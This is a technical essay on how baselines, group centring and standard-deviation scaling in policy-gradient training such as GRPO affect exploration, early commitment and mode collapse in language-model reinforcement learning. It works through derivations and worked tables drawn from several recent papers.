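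Keeping a policy's entropy higher does not always increase reward. In a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, natural-gradient agents with the lowest baseline ended up with a policy that reached no goal. Agents with higher baselines kept entropy up and earned more, but did not fully converge. With ordinary gradients, the same shifts in the baseline made little difference. When the shifts were scaled to the size of the advantages, the higher baseline again preserved entropy but reduced the reward.

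### How subtracting the mean protects the best option

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves a formal version of these observations. Without a baseline, and with positive rewards, a policy trained with the natural policy gradient has a positive probability of permanently ceasing to choose the best option. If the trainer subtracts the policy's exact mean reward, and sets the step size suitably when rewards are noisy, the policy converges to the best option with probability 1.

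The explanation rests on the *committal rate*, which Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, introduced to measure how aggressive an update is. Suppose that by chance the policy draws the same option a at every step. The committal rate describes how fast its probability then approaches 1:

$$\kappa(a)=\sup\Big\{\alpha\ge 0:\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\,t^{\alpha}\,[1-\pi_t(a)]<\infty\Big\}$$

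The rate is 1 if the remaining probability 1 − π_t(a) shrinks like 1/t, 2 if it shrinks like 1/t², and infinite if it shrinks exponentially.

The dividing line is a rate of 1, because the chance of drawing a forever is the product of its probabilities at all steps. Suppose the remainder is 1/t² from the second step on. The product is then

$$\prod_{t=2}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac{1}{t^2}\Big)=\frac12$$

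so half of such policies would never try anything else. If the remainder is 1/t, the product up to step T is 1/T, which goes to zero, and the policy is certain to try another option eventually.

Without a baseline, each repeated draw of a under the natural gradient raises its logit by at least a fixed amount, so the remainder shrinks exponentially and the committal rate is infinite. With the mean subtracted, and rewards between 0 and 1, the advantage of the repeated option is

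$$r(a)-\sum_{a'}\pi(a')\,r(a')=\sum_{a'\neq a}\pi(a')\,[r(a)-r(a')]\ \le\ 1-\pi(a)$$

As the policy's probability of choosing a approaches 1, its mean reward approaches the reward of a, so the advantage of a approaches zero. The logit of a now grows only logarithmically in t, and the committal rate falls to exactly 1.

The paper's "automatic exploration" lemma states the consequence for the best option a*:

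$$\inf_{t\ge 1}\pi_t(a^*)>0\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

In any given run, the probability of the best option stays above some positive floor, wherever training started. If an inferior option dominates, the policy will still eventually draw a better one. As the better option gains probability, the policy's mean reward rises above the dominant option's reward. The dominant option's advantage then becomes negative, so further draws of it reduce its probability. The variance of these natural-gradient updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance can't explain why the best option's probability stays above the floor.

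This contradicts the claim that subtracting the mean suppresses exploration. In this setting, not subtracting the mean makes the policy commit too early. But the lemma sets a floor only for the option with the highest fixed reward, so it does not cover a strategy that would become the best after practice.

The floor can also be very low. In a simulation from the paper, a policy chose among 20 options with very noisy rewards. The best option was worth about 0.97 and the runner-up about 0.95, and the policy started with an 88% probability of choosing the runner-up. Its reward stayed near 0.95 for about eight million updates before it moved to the best option.

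### Ordinary gradients are more forgiving

The permanent losses above depend on the natural gradient. An ordinary policy-gradient step after drawing option a changes the logits by

$$\Delta\theta_a=\eta\,(1-\pi(a))(R-b),\qquad \Delta\theta_{a'}=-\eta\,\pi(a')(R-b)\ \text{ for } a'\neq a$$

where η is the step size. The factor 1 − π(a) shrinks as the policy becomes certain, so it slows commitment even without a baseline. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that this method reaches the best option with probability 1 when the constant step size is small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the proof to any constant step size. Both proofs use no baseline and assume that no two options have the same mean reward.

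Mei and colleagues (2021) show that if a method has no outside information about which option is best but reaches it with probability 1, its shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than 1/t. Any method that converges faster without such information has some probability of ending on the wrong option. Drawing a fixed number of samples per step does not remove this trade-off.

For ordinary gradients, then, a baseline isn't needed to avoid permanent loss in a bandit, but it can affect how long the policy stays stuck. When Chung and colleagues repeated the three-option test with ordinary gradients from a uniform start, some runs with the low baseline did not reach the best option in the time allowed, while all runs with the other baselines did. *Small steps no more* reports similar delays from large steps. In its experiment, policies were trained on four options for a million updates, with ten runs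 at each step size. All runs converged at step sizes of 1 and 10, but one run at 100 and three runs at 1,000 were still far from the best reward.

Language-model training fits neither case exactly. The 2021 paper calls the natural gradient the prototype for PPO, and GRPO uses PPO's clipped objective. Training also commonly uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, so the updates are not ordinary gradient steps.

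### Strategies that the group did not sample

A strategy that is absent from a group cannot earn an advantage, but the update can still change its probability. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, derive the change under the assumption that every possible behaviour has its own logit h. Their Theorem 1 starts from the derivative of the softmax. Raising the log-probability of behaviour k pushes the logit of behaviour i by 1 − π_i if i and k are the same, and by −π_i if they are different. Weighting by the advantages and summing over the group gives

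$$\Delta h_i=\eta\,\big[\mathbb{1}(i\in\text{group})\,A_i-C\,\pi_i\big],\qquad C=\sum_{k\in\text{group}}A_k$$

For an unsampled behaviour, only the second term remains. If the rewards are positive and the trainer does not centre them, C is positive and the logit goes down. Centring on the group mean makes C zero, so the logit does not move. If the advantages sum to a negative number, the logit goes up. In the ten-rollout example, C is +5 under plain REINFORCE, 0 under GRPO and −7.5 under REINFORCE++ with a batch much easier than this question.

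Group centring removes the downward push that raw rewards put on strategies the group did not sample. Yu and colleagues emphasise that it provides no upward push either, and conclude that GRPO has no built-in way to explore correct answers it has not sampled. They propose shrinking the advantages of successes to make C negative, and they tested this on mathematical problems.

An unchanged logit does not mean an unchanged probability, however. Softmax divides by the sum over all options, so when C is zero, the new probability of an unsampled behaviour u is

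$$\pi_u^{\text{new}}=\frac{\pi_u}{\sum_i \pi_i\,e^{\Delta h_i}}$$

If the update raises an option that was already common and lowers a rarer one, the denominator exceeds 1 and the probability of u falls. To see how much this matters, suppose a policy searches once with probability 60%, twice with 30% and three times with 10%. It draws two rollouts, neither of which searches three times, and takes a step of size 0.5. Applying the theorem gives:

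| The two rollouts | Baseline | Sum of advantages C | Logit of three searches | Probability of three searches (was 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search succeeds, two searches fail | none | +1 | −0.05 | 8.8% |
| One search succeeds, two searches fail | group mean | 0 | unchanged | 9.1% |
| One search fails, two searches succeed | group mean | 0 | unchanged | 10.5% |
| One search fails, two searches fail | fixed at 0.5 | −1 | +0.05 | 10.4% |
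| Both rollouts search twice and fail | fixed at 0.5 | −1 | +0.05 | 9.3% |

In the second row, centring leaves the logit unchanged, but the probability still falls, by slightly less than with raw rewards. Yu and colleagues say in their appendix that the probabilities of unsampled responses stay constant under GRPO, but their theorem supports this only for the logits. They also expect a negative sum to make every unsampled response more likely, and the last row is a counterexample. In that row, the two-search rollouts fail and lose probability, but most of it goes to the one-search strategy, because the push −Cπ is largest for options that are already common. A negative sum is therefore a poor way to revive rare strategies specifically.

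It also carries a risk that Yu and colleagues do point out. In the fourth row, searching once has just failed, yet its probability rises from 60% to 62.6%, because its penalty of −0.5 is smaller than the push of +0.6 it gets for being common. Yu and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why training can become unstable late on, when confident wrong answers displace correct ones.

### What does not carry over to language models

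The proofs above are for *tabular* policies, which have a separate logit for every option, whereas a language model produces every response with the same weights. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the bandit guarantee to logits that are linear functions of shared parameters, but only under conditions on the features that describe the options, and a large neural network is far from linear.

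Parameter sharing also limits how well the theorem on unsampled behaviours applies to language models. A long response may have such a small probability that −Cπ is practically zero whether or not the trainer centres rewards. If each response had its own logit, training would therefore hardly affect responses outside the group. In a language model, the effect on unsampled responses depends mostly on how the model generalises from the sampled ones. The theorem is more informative about a choice among a few strategies, or about the next token, because single options can then have substantial probability.

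The 2023 proof also uses a different baseline from GRPO. It subtracts the policy's exact mean reward, which *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* calls unrealistic, and leaves estimated baselines as an open question. GRPO estimates the mean from the same few rollouts that it scores. In one respect, this makes early commitment even less likely than with the exact mean. If all rollouts in a group use the same strategy, their centred advantages add up to zero. By the theorem of Yu and colleagues, applied to strategies instead of single responses, the logits of all strategies then do not change. Repeatedly drawing one strategy therefore cannot by itself make the policy favour it more, however lucky the rewards. Groups with a mixture of strategies can still produce misleading updates, because one unlucky failure may be the only evidence about a rare strategy.

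None of the positive results for the mean baseline includes GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The 2021 paper gives a reason to doubt that rescaling is harmless. It found that dividing each gradient by its length speeds up learning when the gradients are exact, but when they are sampled, it creates a positive probability of converging to any option, including the worst. GRPO divides by a different quantity, so this result does not directly apply to it.

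Real trainers also add steps that the bandit proofs leave out, such as the clipping in PPO and GRPO. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyses the two sides of the clipping rule separately. Clipping updates with negative advantages raises entropy, and clipping those with positive advantages lowers it. A run can therefore lose entropy for reasons unrelated to its baseline.

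Numerical precision can also affect entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on AppWorld, a set of agent tasks in simulated apps. Entropy had previously collapsed in this setting under DAPO, a variant of GRPO with asymmetric clipping, but it rose rapidly after the researchers fixed problems with numerical precision. They suggest that such problems, rather than the algorithms themselves, may have caused some of the entropy collapses in earlier work.

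### A check with neural networks

*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) reports a test outside the bandit setting, though with very small networks. The agent bids in five auctions per episode against a competitor who always bids 5. Winning costs money but earns a payment at the end, and an agent that loses every auction gets exactly zero. The agent starts with bids around 10, so it wins at first. It should learn to bid just above 5, but an update that lowers its bids slightly too far puts them below 5, where every reward is zero and plain REINFORCE learns nothing.

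One study compared REINFORCE with and without a learned baseline, using three random seeds per setting. In the first set-up, which used fixed learning rates, the baseline did not help. With or without it, all three runs collapsed early at the lowest rate, while at the middle rate two collapsed and the third stayed at a low reward. At the highest rate, no run reached a useful reward. A policy can therefore collapse without any centring, and a baseline does not always prevent it.

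The baseline did help after Kumar and colleagues replaced the network's output function with a smoother one. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, all runs finished with high reward, but those without a baseline repeatedly dropped out of the high-reward region, and those with one did so much less often. They explain that a positive baseline gives losing bids a negative advantage, which pushes the policy back towards winning while it still wins sometimes. Once winning bids have practically disappeared from the samples, the baseline no longer pushes the policy systematically towards recovery. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the baseline did not prevent failure.

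Limiting the size of each update had a larger effect. With the original output function and a cap on how far the parameters could move per update, all REINFORCE runs kept a high reward, with or without the baseline. This fits the bandit results, in which early commitment was more likely and the baseline mattered most when updates were large.

A method that also used a learned value network to estimate future rewards still collapsed in some runs with the cap in place. Kumar and colleagues compared the network's estimates with simulated returns near one collapse in an uncapped run. Raising the bid just past 5 increased the true value from about 10 to about 15, but the network's estimate fell from about 0 to about −5. The method used these estimates to rank the bids, not only as a baseline, so the error pushed the agent towards losing. A baseline that ignores the chosen action, such as the policy's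 mean reward, cannot reverse a ranking in this way.

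## Small groups, rare successes and division by the standard deviation

The bandit theorems allow as many draws of a rare option as necessary, but LLM training usually samples only 8 or 16 rollouts per question. A strategy with probability q appears in a group of G rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − q)^G, so one that the policy uses 2% of the time appears in about 15% of groups of 8 and 73% of groups of 64. No normalisation method can credit the strategy in a group where it doesn't appear.

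The strategy must also succeed. If it succeeds one time in four, as searching three times does in the running example, the chance that a group contains a success with that strategy is 4% for a group of 8 and 27% for a group of 64.

For a fixed number of rollouts per step, larger groups do not make the policy use the strategy more often. With 512 rollouts, a trainer can take 64 questions with 8 rollouts each, or 8 questions with 64 each, and should expect about ten uses of the strategy either way. Small groups spread those uses over many questions, usually one per group, while large groups compare them with more alternatives on fewer questions. Small groups therefore lose little if the model carries what it learns about searching from one question to the next. They lose more if a question has an unusual solution of its own, because the policy may not find it in so few attempts.

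### What division does to a lone success

Suppose one rollout in a group of eight succeeds. The group mean is 0.125, so centring gives the success an advantage of 0.875 and each failure −0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.33, changes the advantages to 2.65 and −0.38. Under GRPO, a lone success in a group of size G gets an advantage of √(G−1). Dividing by the standard deviation therefore amplifies rare successes, which should help a strategy that sometimes works where nothing else does.

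Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies rare failures as much as rare successes. If seven one-search rollouts succeed and the only three-search rollout fails, the failure gets an advantage of −2.65 instead of −0.875. Scaling therefore favours an unusual strategy on hard questions, where it may produce the only success, and works against it on easy ones, where it may produce the only failure.

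To compare whole questions, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, add up the sizes of all the advantages in a group, ignoring their signs. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a share p of successes in the group, GRPO gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}|A_i|=Gp\cdot\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}+G(1-p)\cdot\frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Yu and colleagues prove the same formula. Without scaling, the total is 2Gp(1−p). Dai and colleagues propose dividing by the mean absolute deviation instead, the average distance of the rewards from their mean. The total is then G for every group with mixed outcomes. For groups of eight, the three rules compare as follows.

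| Successes out of 8 | Centring only: a success gets | Total | GRPO: a success gets | Total | Mean absolute deviation: a success gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.75 | 2.65 | 5.3 | 4.00 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.73 | 6.9 | 2.00 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 1.75 | 0.38 | 5.3 | 0.57 | 8 |

The table shows that two seemingly contradictory complaints about GRPO are compatible. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, object that scaling gives too much weight to very hard and very easy questions, while Dai and colleagues object that GRPO gives hard questions too little. A question with one success in eight gets 44% of the weight of an evenly split question under centring alone, 66% under GRPO and 100% under the third rule. GRPO therefore gives it more weight than the gradient of average reward would, but less than equal treatment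 of questions would.

These totals are an upper limit on the size of the update, because the pushes from different rollouts can partly cancel. Bay and Yearick give the exact update for one group:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average gradient directions of its successes and failures. If only one rollout succeeds, s̄₊ is that rollout's gradient direction, which includes the effect of incidental wording. Dividing by σ makes the policy follow this direction more strongly but adds no evidence about which parts of the rollout led to success.

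Small groups also weaken the preference for hard questions that dividing by the standard deviation is supposed to create. Bay and Yearick compare the average update in a finite group with its value in a very large one, using a policy with a single adjustable number per question. With a group of 8, the average update is 93% of the large-group value on a question the policy solves half the time, but 54% on a question it solves 5% of the time. Reaching 95% on the harder question would take 69 rollouts. By the same formulas, dividing by the standard deviation would raise the weight of the harder question relative to the easier one by a factor of 2.3 in very large groups, but only 1.3 in groups of 8.

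The same pattern appears in real data. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates measured from 64 attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would contribute 13.9% of the total update without dividing by the standard deviation and 24.7% with it. In a simulated training run with groups of 8, the division raised their share from 14.3% to 17.0%.

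In that run of 150 steps on 6,000 questions, the hardest quarter of the questions reached an average success rate of 0.99 with scaling and 0.88 without. Each question had its own parameter, so learning on one could not affect another. The standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every step. Unless the learning rates compensated for this, part of the gap reflects faster learning in general.

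In Dai and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, switching from the standard deviation to the mean absolute deviation raised the average score over six mathematics benchmarks by 0.94 points, and giving hard questions extra weight added 1.14. GRPO and Dr. GRPO scored 37.6 and 37.4. Changing the weight on hard questions seems to change the score by only a point or two.

### When every attempt fails

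With rewards of 0 and 1, none of these rules helps if all eight attempts fail, because every advantage is then zero. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time, every attempt fails in 66% of groups of 8 rollouts and 4% of groups of 64. If the reward also has a small secondary part, perhaps for format, scaling can magnify tiny differences in it when every attempt fails.

An all-fail group is a missed opportunity to reinforce a low-reward strategy, but it does no direct damage, since the update does not push the strategy down. If the trainer only centres the rewards, all-fail groups do not distort the average update either. Including their zero updates, the average is still (G−1)/G of the true gradient at every level of difficulty. The model learns from the question through the third of its groups that contain a success.

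Groups with no signal are common. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, 44% of groups of 8 would be all correct or all incorrect, falling to 17% with groups of 64. They assume that the 4.0% of problems Llama never solved and the 7.2% it always solved give no signal at any group size. This is too pessimistic for some of these problems, since one with a true success rate of 1% has about an even chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts.

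*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports collapse rates of 28–45% in actual training, for models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Over 245 runs, the rate early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. But the runs mixed five model sizes, seven levels of difficulty and seven group sizes. A weak model on hard questions will have many all-fail groups and finish with low accuracy whether or not one causes the other.

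The paper's remedy adds made-up rewards to the group before computing the mean and standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, these are small positive numbers, so every real attempt falls below the new mean. If just over half of the groups in the batch have uniform rewards, the rule adds six made-up rewards to a failed group of eight, and each real attempt gets an advantage of −0.73. The paper reports accuracy gains of 4 to 6 points. The effect on exploration is mixed, because a rare strategy tried on an impossible question now receives a penalty that GRPO would not have given it.

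Other remedies are meant to make a real success in the group more likely. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4-Turbo rephrase each training question three times. The policy answered the original and each rephrasing eight times, and all 32 answers formed one group. Before training, the share of groups with identical rewards was 18.6% lower than with ordinary groups of eight for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 13.8% lower for Qwen3-4B-Base. Some of that drop must come from the larger group, since on Big-Math, going from 8 to 32 answers would cut the share from 44% to 23% without any rephrasing.

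The results after training are more convincing. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, average pass@32 on four competition benchmarks was 53.5% with GRPO and 59.7% with rephrasing. Le and colleagues also gave GRPO 32 answers per question, but this helped only modestly. Rephrasing still beat these larger groups by 3.5 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by 1.4 points on the 2025 AIME. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the margins were 6.9 and 2.1 points. DAPO, which replaces groups that have uniform rewards with newly sampled ones, averaged 54.6% with the smaller model, about one point above GRPO. Replacing uninformative groups therefore helped much less than rephrasing, which changes what the policy tries.

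Written feedback can also produce a success for a group that has none. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed the model its failed attempts with critiques and asked for improved answers. If the original group had no success but an improved answer was correct, that answer replaced one of the failures. The method made all-fail groups 32% less frequent. On three benchmarks of open-ended conversation, it matched the final score of ordinary training in less than half as many steps. With Qwen-3-8B, accuracy rose from 55.1% under GRPO to 58.5% on the 2024 AIME, and from 38.0% to 41.7% on the 2025 AIME. The critic had seen the correct answers to the maths problems, so these gains reflect extra information as well as better exploration.

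Questions can also be too easy. Dai and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 rewrite training questions to make them harder without changing the answers, for example by turning a given number into a separate sub-problem. Adding the rewritten questions raised GRPO's average by 3.4 points, several times the gain from changing the denominator. When they used their own method instead of GRPO and kept the amount of training equal, the gain was still 2.3 points.

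### Does the group mean overstate success on hard questions?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, look only at groups with mixed outcomes, since the others produce no update. They prove that the mean of these groups is, on average, higher than the policy's true success rate for questions it solves less than half the time, and lower for questions it solves more than half the time.

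The reason is simple selection. Take a question with a true success rate of 0.05 and groups of eight. Over all groups, the mean is right on average. But 66% of groups have a mean of zero and drop out, so the remaining 34% must account for the whole average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{group mean}\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{p\,(1-p^{G-1})}{1-(1-p)^G-p^G}=\frac{0.05}{0.337}\approx0.149$$

Only mixed groups, which contain both correct and wrong answers, contribute to learning. A mixed group of eight has a mean reward of at least 0.125, and the average baseline across such groups is three times the true success rate of 0.05. A correct answer in these groups therefore gets an average advantage of 0.83, compared with 0.95 if the baseline were the true rate. Yang and colleagues conclude that GRPO learns too little from hard questions and too much from easy ones.

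The theorem is correct, but this conclusion does not follow for centring alone. The average of 0.83 is 0.95 multiplied by (G−1)/G, which is 7/8 here. Correct answers in mixed groups lose about 12% in the same way on a question that the policy solves half the time. With the leave-one-out baseline, a correct answer to the hard question gets exactly 0.95 on average. The average update on the hard question over all groups is 7/8 of the true gradient. Since 66% of groups contribute nothing, the average update in the mixed groups must be about 2.6 times the true gradient, which makes up for the groups that produce no update.

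With scaling, a correct answer to this question gets a smaller advantage in small groups than in large ones. Using the true mean and standard deviation, its advantage would be 4.36. In groups of eight, it averages 2.35, or 54% of that, which is again the figure from Bay and Yearick. Small groups therefore reduce the extra weight that scaling gives hard questions. Whether this is a bias to correct depends on whether one wanted the extra weight.

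Yang and colleagues' correction keeps a running estimate C of the policy's success rate over recent batches and multiplies each advantage by

$$\lambda\,\exp\big(\pm\,|\hat p-C|\big)$$

where p̂ is the group mean and λ is a constant. The sign is positive for correct answers to questions harder than C and for wrong answers to questions easier than C, and negative otherwise. If C is 0.5, a lone success among eight gets 1.45 times its usual weight and the failures 0.69 times theirs, before multiplying by λ.

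On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised GRPO's average from 46.5 to 48.7 with Qwen3-4B-Base, from 49.6 to 52.5 with Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 25.7 to 27.1 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On MATH500, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 3.4 points on the hardest problems and hardly changed on the rest. The gains look real, but they do not confirm the diagnosis, because the bias depends on group size while the weight does not, and replacing the running estimate with a fixed 0.5 still gave 47.8.

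The correction also makes the advantages in the example add up to about +2.0 (with λ = 1) instead of zero. By the theorem of Yu and colleagues from the previous section, a positive sum lowers the logits of behaviours that the group did not sample, so they recommend making the advantages for successes smaller instead. On hard questions, the correction therefore strengthens learning from a rare success but leaves less room for strategies not yet sampled, while their method does the reverse.

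### Scaling as an adaptive step size

The best theoretical defence of scaling is based on curvature, not on rare strategies. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats the standard deviation as a measure of curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the policy moves. A long step can overshoot where curvature is high, so a standard rule is to make the step size inversely proportional to a bound on the curvature.

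When a policy's logits are linear in its parameters and each question has exactly one correct answer, the curvature of a question's success rate p is provably at most proportional to p(1−p). But p changes during a step, so the bound has to hold in a neighbourhood of the current parameters. The bound for the neighbourhood is proportional to √(p(1−p)), the standard deviation of the reward. Dividing the gradient by the standard deviation therefore lets the policy take longer steps where the curvature is lower.

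GRPO has a better guaranteed rate of convergence than centring alone if the gradients of different questions do not interfere with each other and the standard deviation of the reward, averaged over questions and training steps, is below 0.4. A question's standard deviation is below 0.4 when the policy solves it less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. The proof compares guaranteed rates, not actual speeds, and assumes exact gradients, whereas GRPO estimates both the gradient and the standard deviation from a few rollouts.

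Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with and without division by the standard deviation, using groups of eight and subtracting the group mean in both cases. Division made no difference for the first 100 steps. By step 300, the model trained with it scored about 3 points higher on the easy questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and about 7 points higher on the hard ones. The gap then narrowed but did not close.

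With a 7-billion-parameter model, the outcome depended on the training questions. On a harder set, dividing by the group's standard deviation did best on held-out problems, followed by dividing by the batch's standard deviation and then by no division, but each method was run only once. On a set that the model had largely solved, the differences between the three were no larger than the variation between random seeds. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* had claimed in its 2025 abstract that normalisation "consistently improves stability and convergence". The 2026 version limits the benefit to training sets whose questions still differ in difficulty.

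The assumptions held only in part. Curvature and reward variance had a correlation of 0.41 when measured at the same point in training. The gradients of different questions barely interfered at first but interfered more as training went on. Ge and colleagues therefore added a variant that picks questions in proportion to their standard deviation and then divides by it. The two factors cancel on average, so the variant follows the plain gradient of average reward while spending no rollouts on solved questions. It had a small lead on the largely solved set. Some of the benefit of scaling may therefore be available without changing which questions count most.

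The defence is about how fast the policy learns each question. In the earlier model of choice and skill, changing that speed does not by itself give a low-reward strategy more time to improve.

### Group or batch statistics

A trainer can also take the mean, the standard deviation or both from the whole batch. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 questions per batch and 8 rollouts per question. Normalising with both statistics from the batch was sensitive to the scale of the rewards, while using both from the group worked under every reward setting tested. The most robust option was Hu and colleagues' hybrid, which takes the mean from the group and the standard deviation from the batch.

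Their tests on easy and hard data suggest why. On easy questions, the policy soon gave nearly uniform answers, the standard deviation became very small, and dividing by it produced large, unstable updates. Removing the division helped. On hard questions, rewards stayed varied and the division made little difference. A batch-wide standard deviation does not shrink just because one group has nearly identical rewards, so it avoids the advantage of −2.65 for a lone failure on an easy question, but it also removes the matching boost for a lone success on a hard one.

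*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a later study at larger scale, compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing. It adopted the batch version as "theoretically sound and marginally better". Ge and colleagues found that the group version did better on their harder sets, so the evidence does not establish that any one option is best in general. The differences are mostly small, so the choice of denominator is unlikely to cause a dramatic loss of exploration.

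Sharing the *mean* across the batch is a bigger change, especially for hard questions. In the running example, 80% of the batch's rollouts succeed, so every failure gets −2 and every success +0.5, whatever the question. An all-fail group now contributes to the update, but its eight identical penalties contain no information about which attempt was better.

The shared mean cancels out on average, like other baselines, but it adds noise. On a question with a 5% success rate, the average squared advantage is about 13 times what it would be if the baseline were the question's own success rate and the denominator stayed the same.

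This noise affects a rare strategy unevenly. Suppose a policy searches three times in 2% of rollouts and once in the rest, and cannot solve a particular question either way. In the 85% of groups without a three-search rollout, the logit of three searches rises by 0.32 times the step size, according to the theorem of Yu and colleagues. If one of the eight rollouts searches three times, the logit falls by 1.68 times the step size, although that rollout did no worse than the other seven. These changes average out to zero over many groups, but a few unlucky draws in a row could make the strategy much rarer. With the group mean as the baseline, neither logit changes in any of these groups.

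## Whether maximising average reward would narrow the policy anyway

The normalisers compared so far change how fast a policy learns, how noisy its updates are and which questions count most, but the policy is still trained to maximise average reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that this objective itself leads a policy to produce one outcome even when others are just as good, however well it explores. If they are right, changing the baseline would not bring back lost strategies.

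### Why the commoner of two right answers grows faster

Suppose a policy picks among outcomes with fixed rewards r_i, using a softmax over logits z_i. Let r̄ be its mean reward and a_i = r_i − r̄ the advantage of outcome i. The gradient of the average reward J is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=\sum_k r_k\,p_k\,(\mathbb 1[i=k]-p_i)=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)=p_i\,a_i$$

Since z_i − z_j is the log of p_i/p_j plus nothing else, exact gradient ascent gives the paper's central equation:

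$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

The derivation uses raw rewards. The mean reward enters through the softmax, not through a baseline, so centring the rewards does not change the effect.

If two outcomes earn the same reward, they have the same advantage a, and the right-hand side becomes a(p_i − p_j). If a is positive, the more common outcome increases its lead over the other. For example, suppose there are two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, with a mean reward of 0.6.

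| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Push on the logit, p × a | Probability after a step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 40% | +0.4 | +0.16 | 46.9% |
| B, correct | 20% | +0.4 | +0.08 | 21.7% |
| Wrong | 40% | −0.6 | −0.24 | 31.4% |

Both correct answers gain, but A gains more, and the ratio between them rises from 2 to 2.17.

Sinha and colleagues describe such a ratio as growing exponentially. That would require a constant advantage, whereas the advantage of a correct answer is the probability of being wrong, which shrinks as the policy improves. If no wrong answer remained, the drift would stop. A softmax policy never quite gets there, so the drift continues ever more slowly. Following the exact gradient from the same starting point gives these values:

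| Attempts that are correct | A's share of correct answers | Training time without scaling | Training time with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 76% | 7 | 3 |
| 99% | 89% | 62 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 541 | 34 |

In the limit, A has all the probability, but the ratio of A's probability to B's eventually grows only as the square root of training time. The policy would lose little variety if training stopped at 90% correct.

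On a single question, scaling again changes only the speed of the drift. When 99% of answers are correct, dividing by the true standard deviation makes the drift ten times as fast. With groups of eight, the drift is only about three times as fast, because most groups contain only correct answers and produce no update. GRPO can therefore end a run of fixed length with less variety than Dr. GRPO, even if both would have equal variety at equal accuracy.

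### How far "inevitable" holds

The natural policy gradient is a counterexample to Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimisation algorithm. With exact gradients, it changes each logit by a_i instead of p_i a_i, so the log-ratio of two outcomes changes at the rate r_i − r_j. This rate is zero for equally good outcomes, so A and B would stay at two to one throughout training.

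Average reward does not favour one correct answer over a mixture of correct answers either. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that every policy that gives only correct answers is optimal, whether it always gives the same one or spreads its probability evenly among them. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, likewise attribute the narrowing to training dynamics, not the binary reward. When strategies are equally good, the objective permits narrowing, and ordinary gradient steps on a softmax cause it. If one strategy is better than the rest and none can improve, the objective does require narrowing, because any use of a worse strategy lowers the average.

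A penalty for leaving the starting model changes the objective. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}}$$

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives this formula and concludes that the policy cannot collapse, because every outcome keeps some probability. *Why does Reverse KL encourage mode collapse in RL?* (2026) points out that the exponential factors cancel for two equally rewarded answers, so the ratio of their probabilities does not change. With the penalty, A and B would stay at two to one.

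Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties, "as long as the objective remains expected return". But adding either term means the objective is no longer expected return alone. In a list of claims at the end of their paper, they write more carefully that probability-weighted updates "contribute to collapse".

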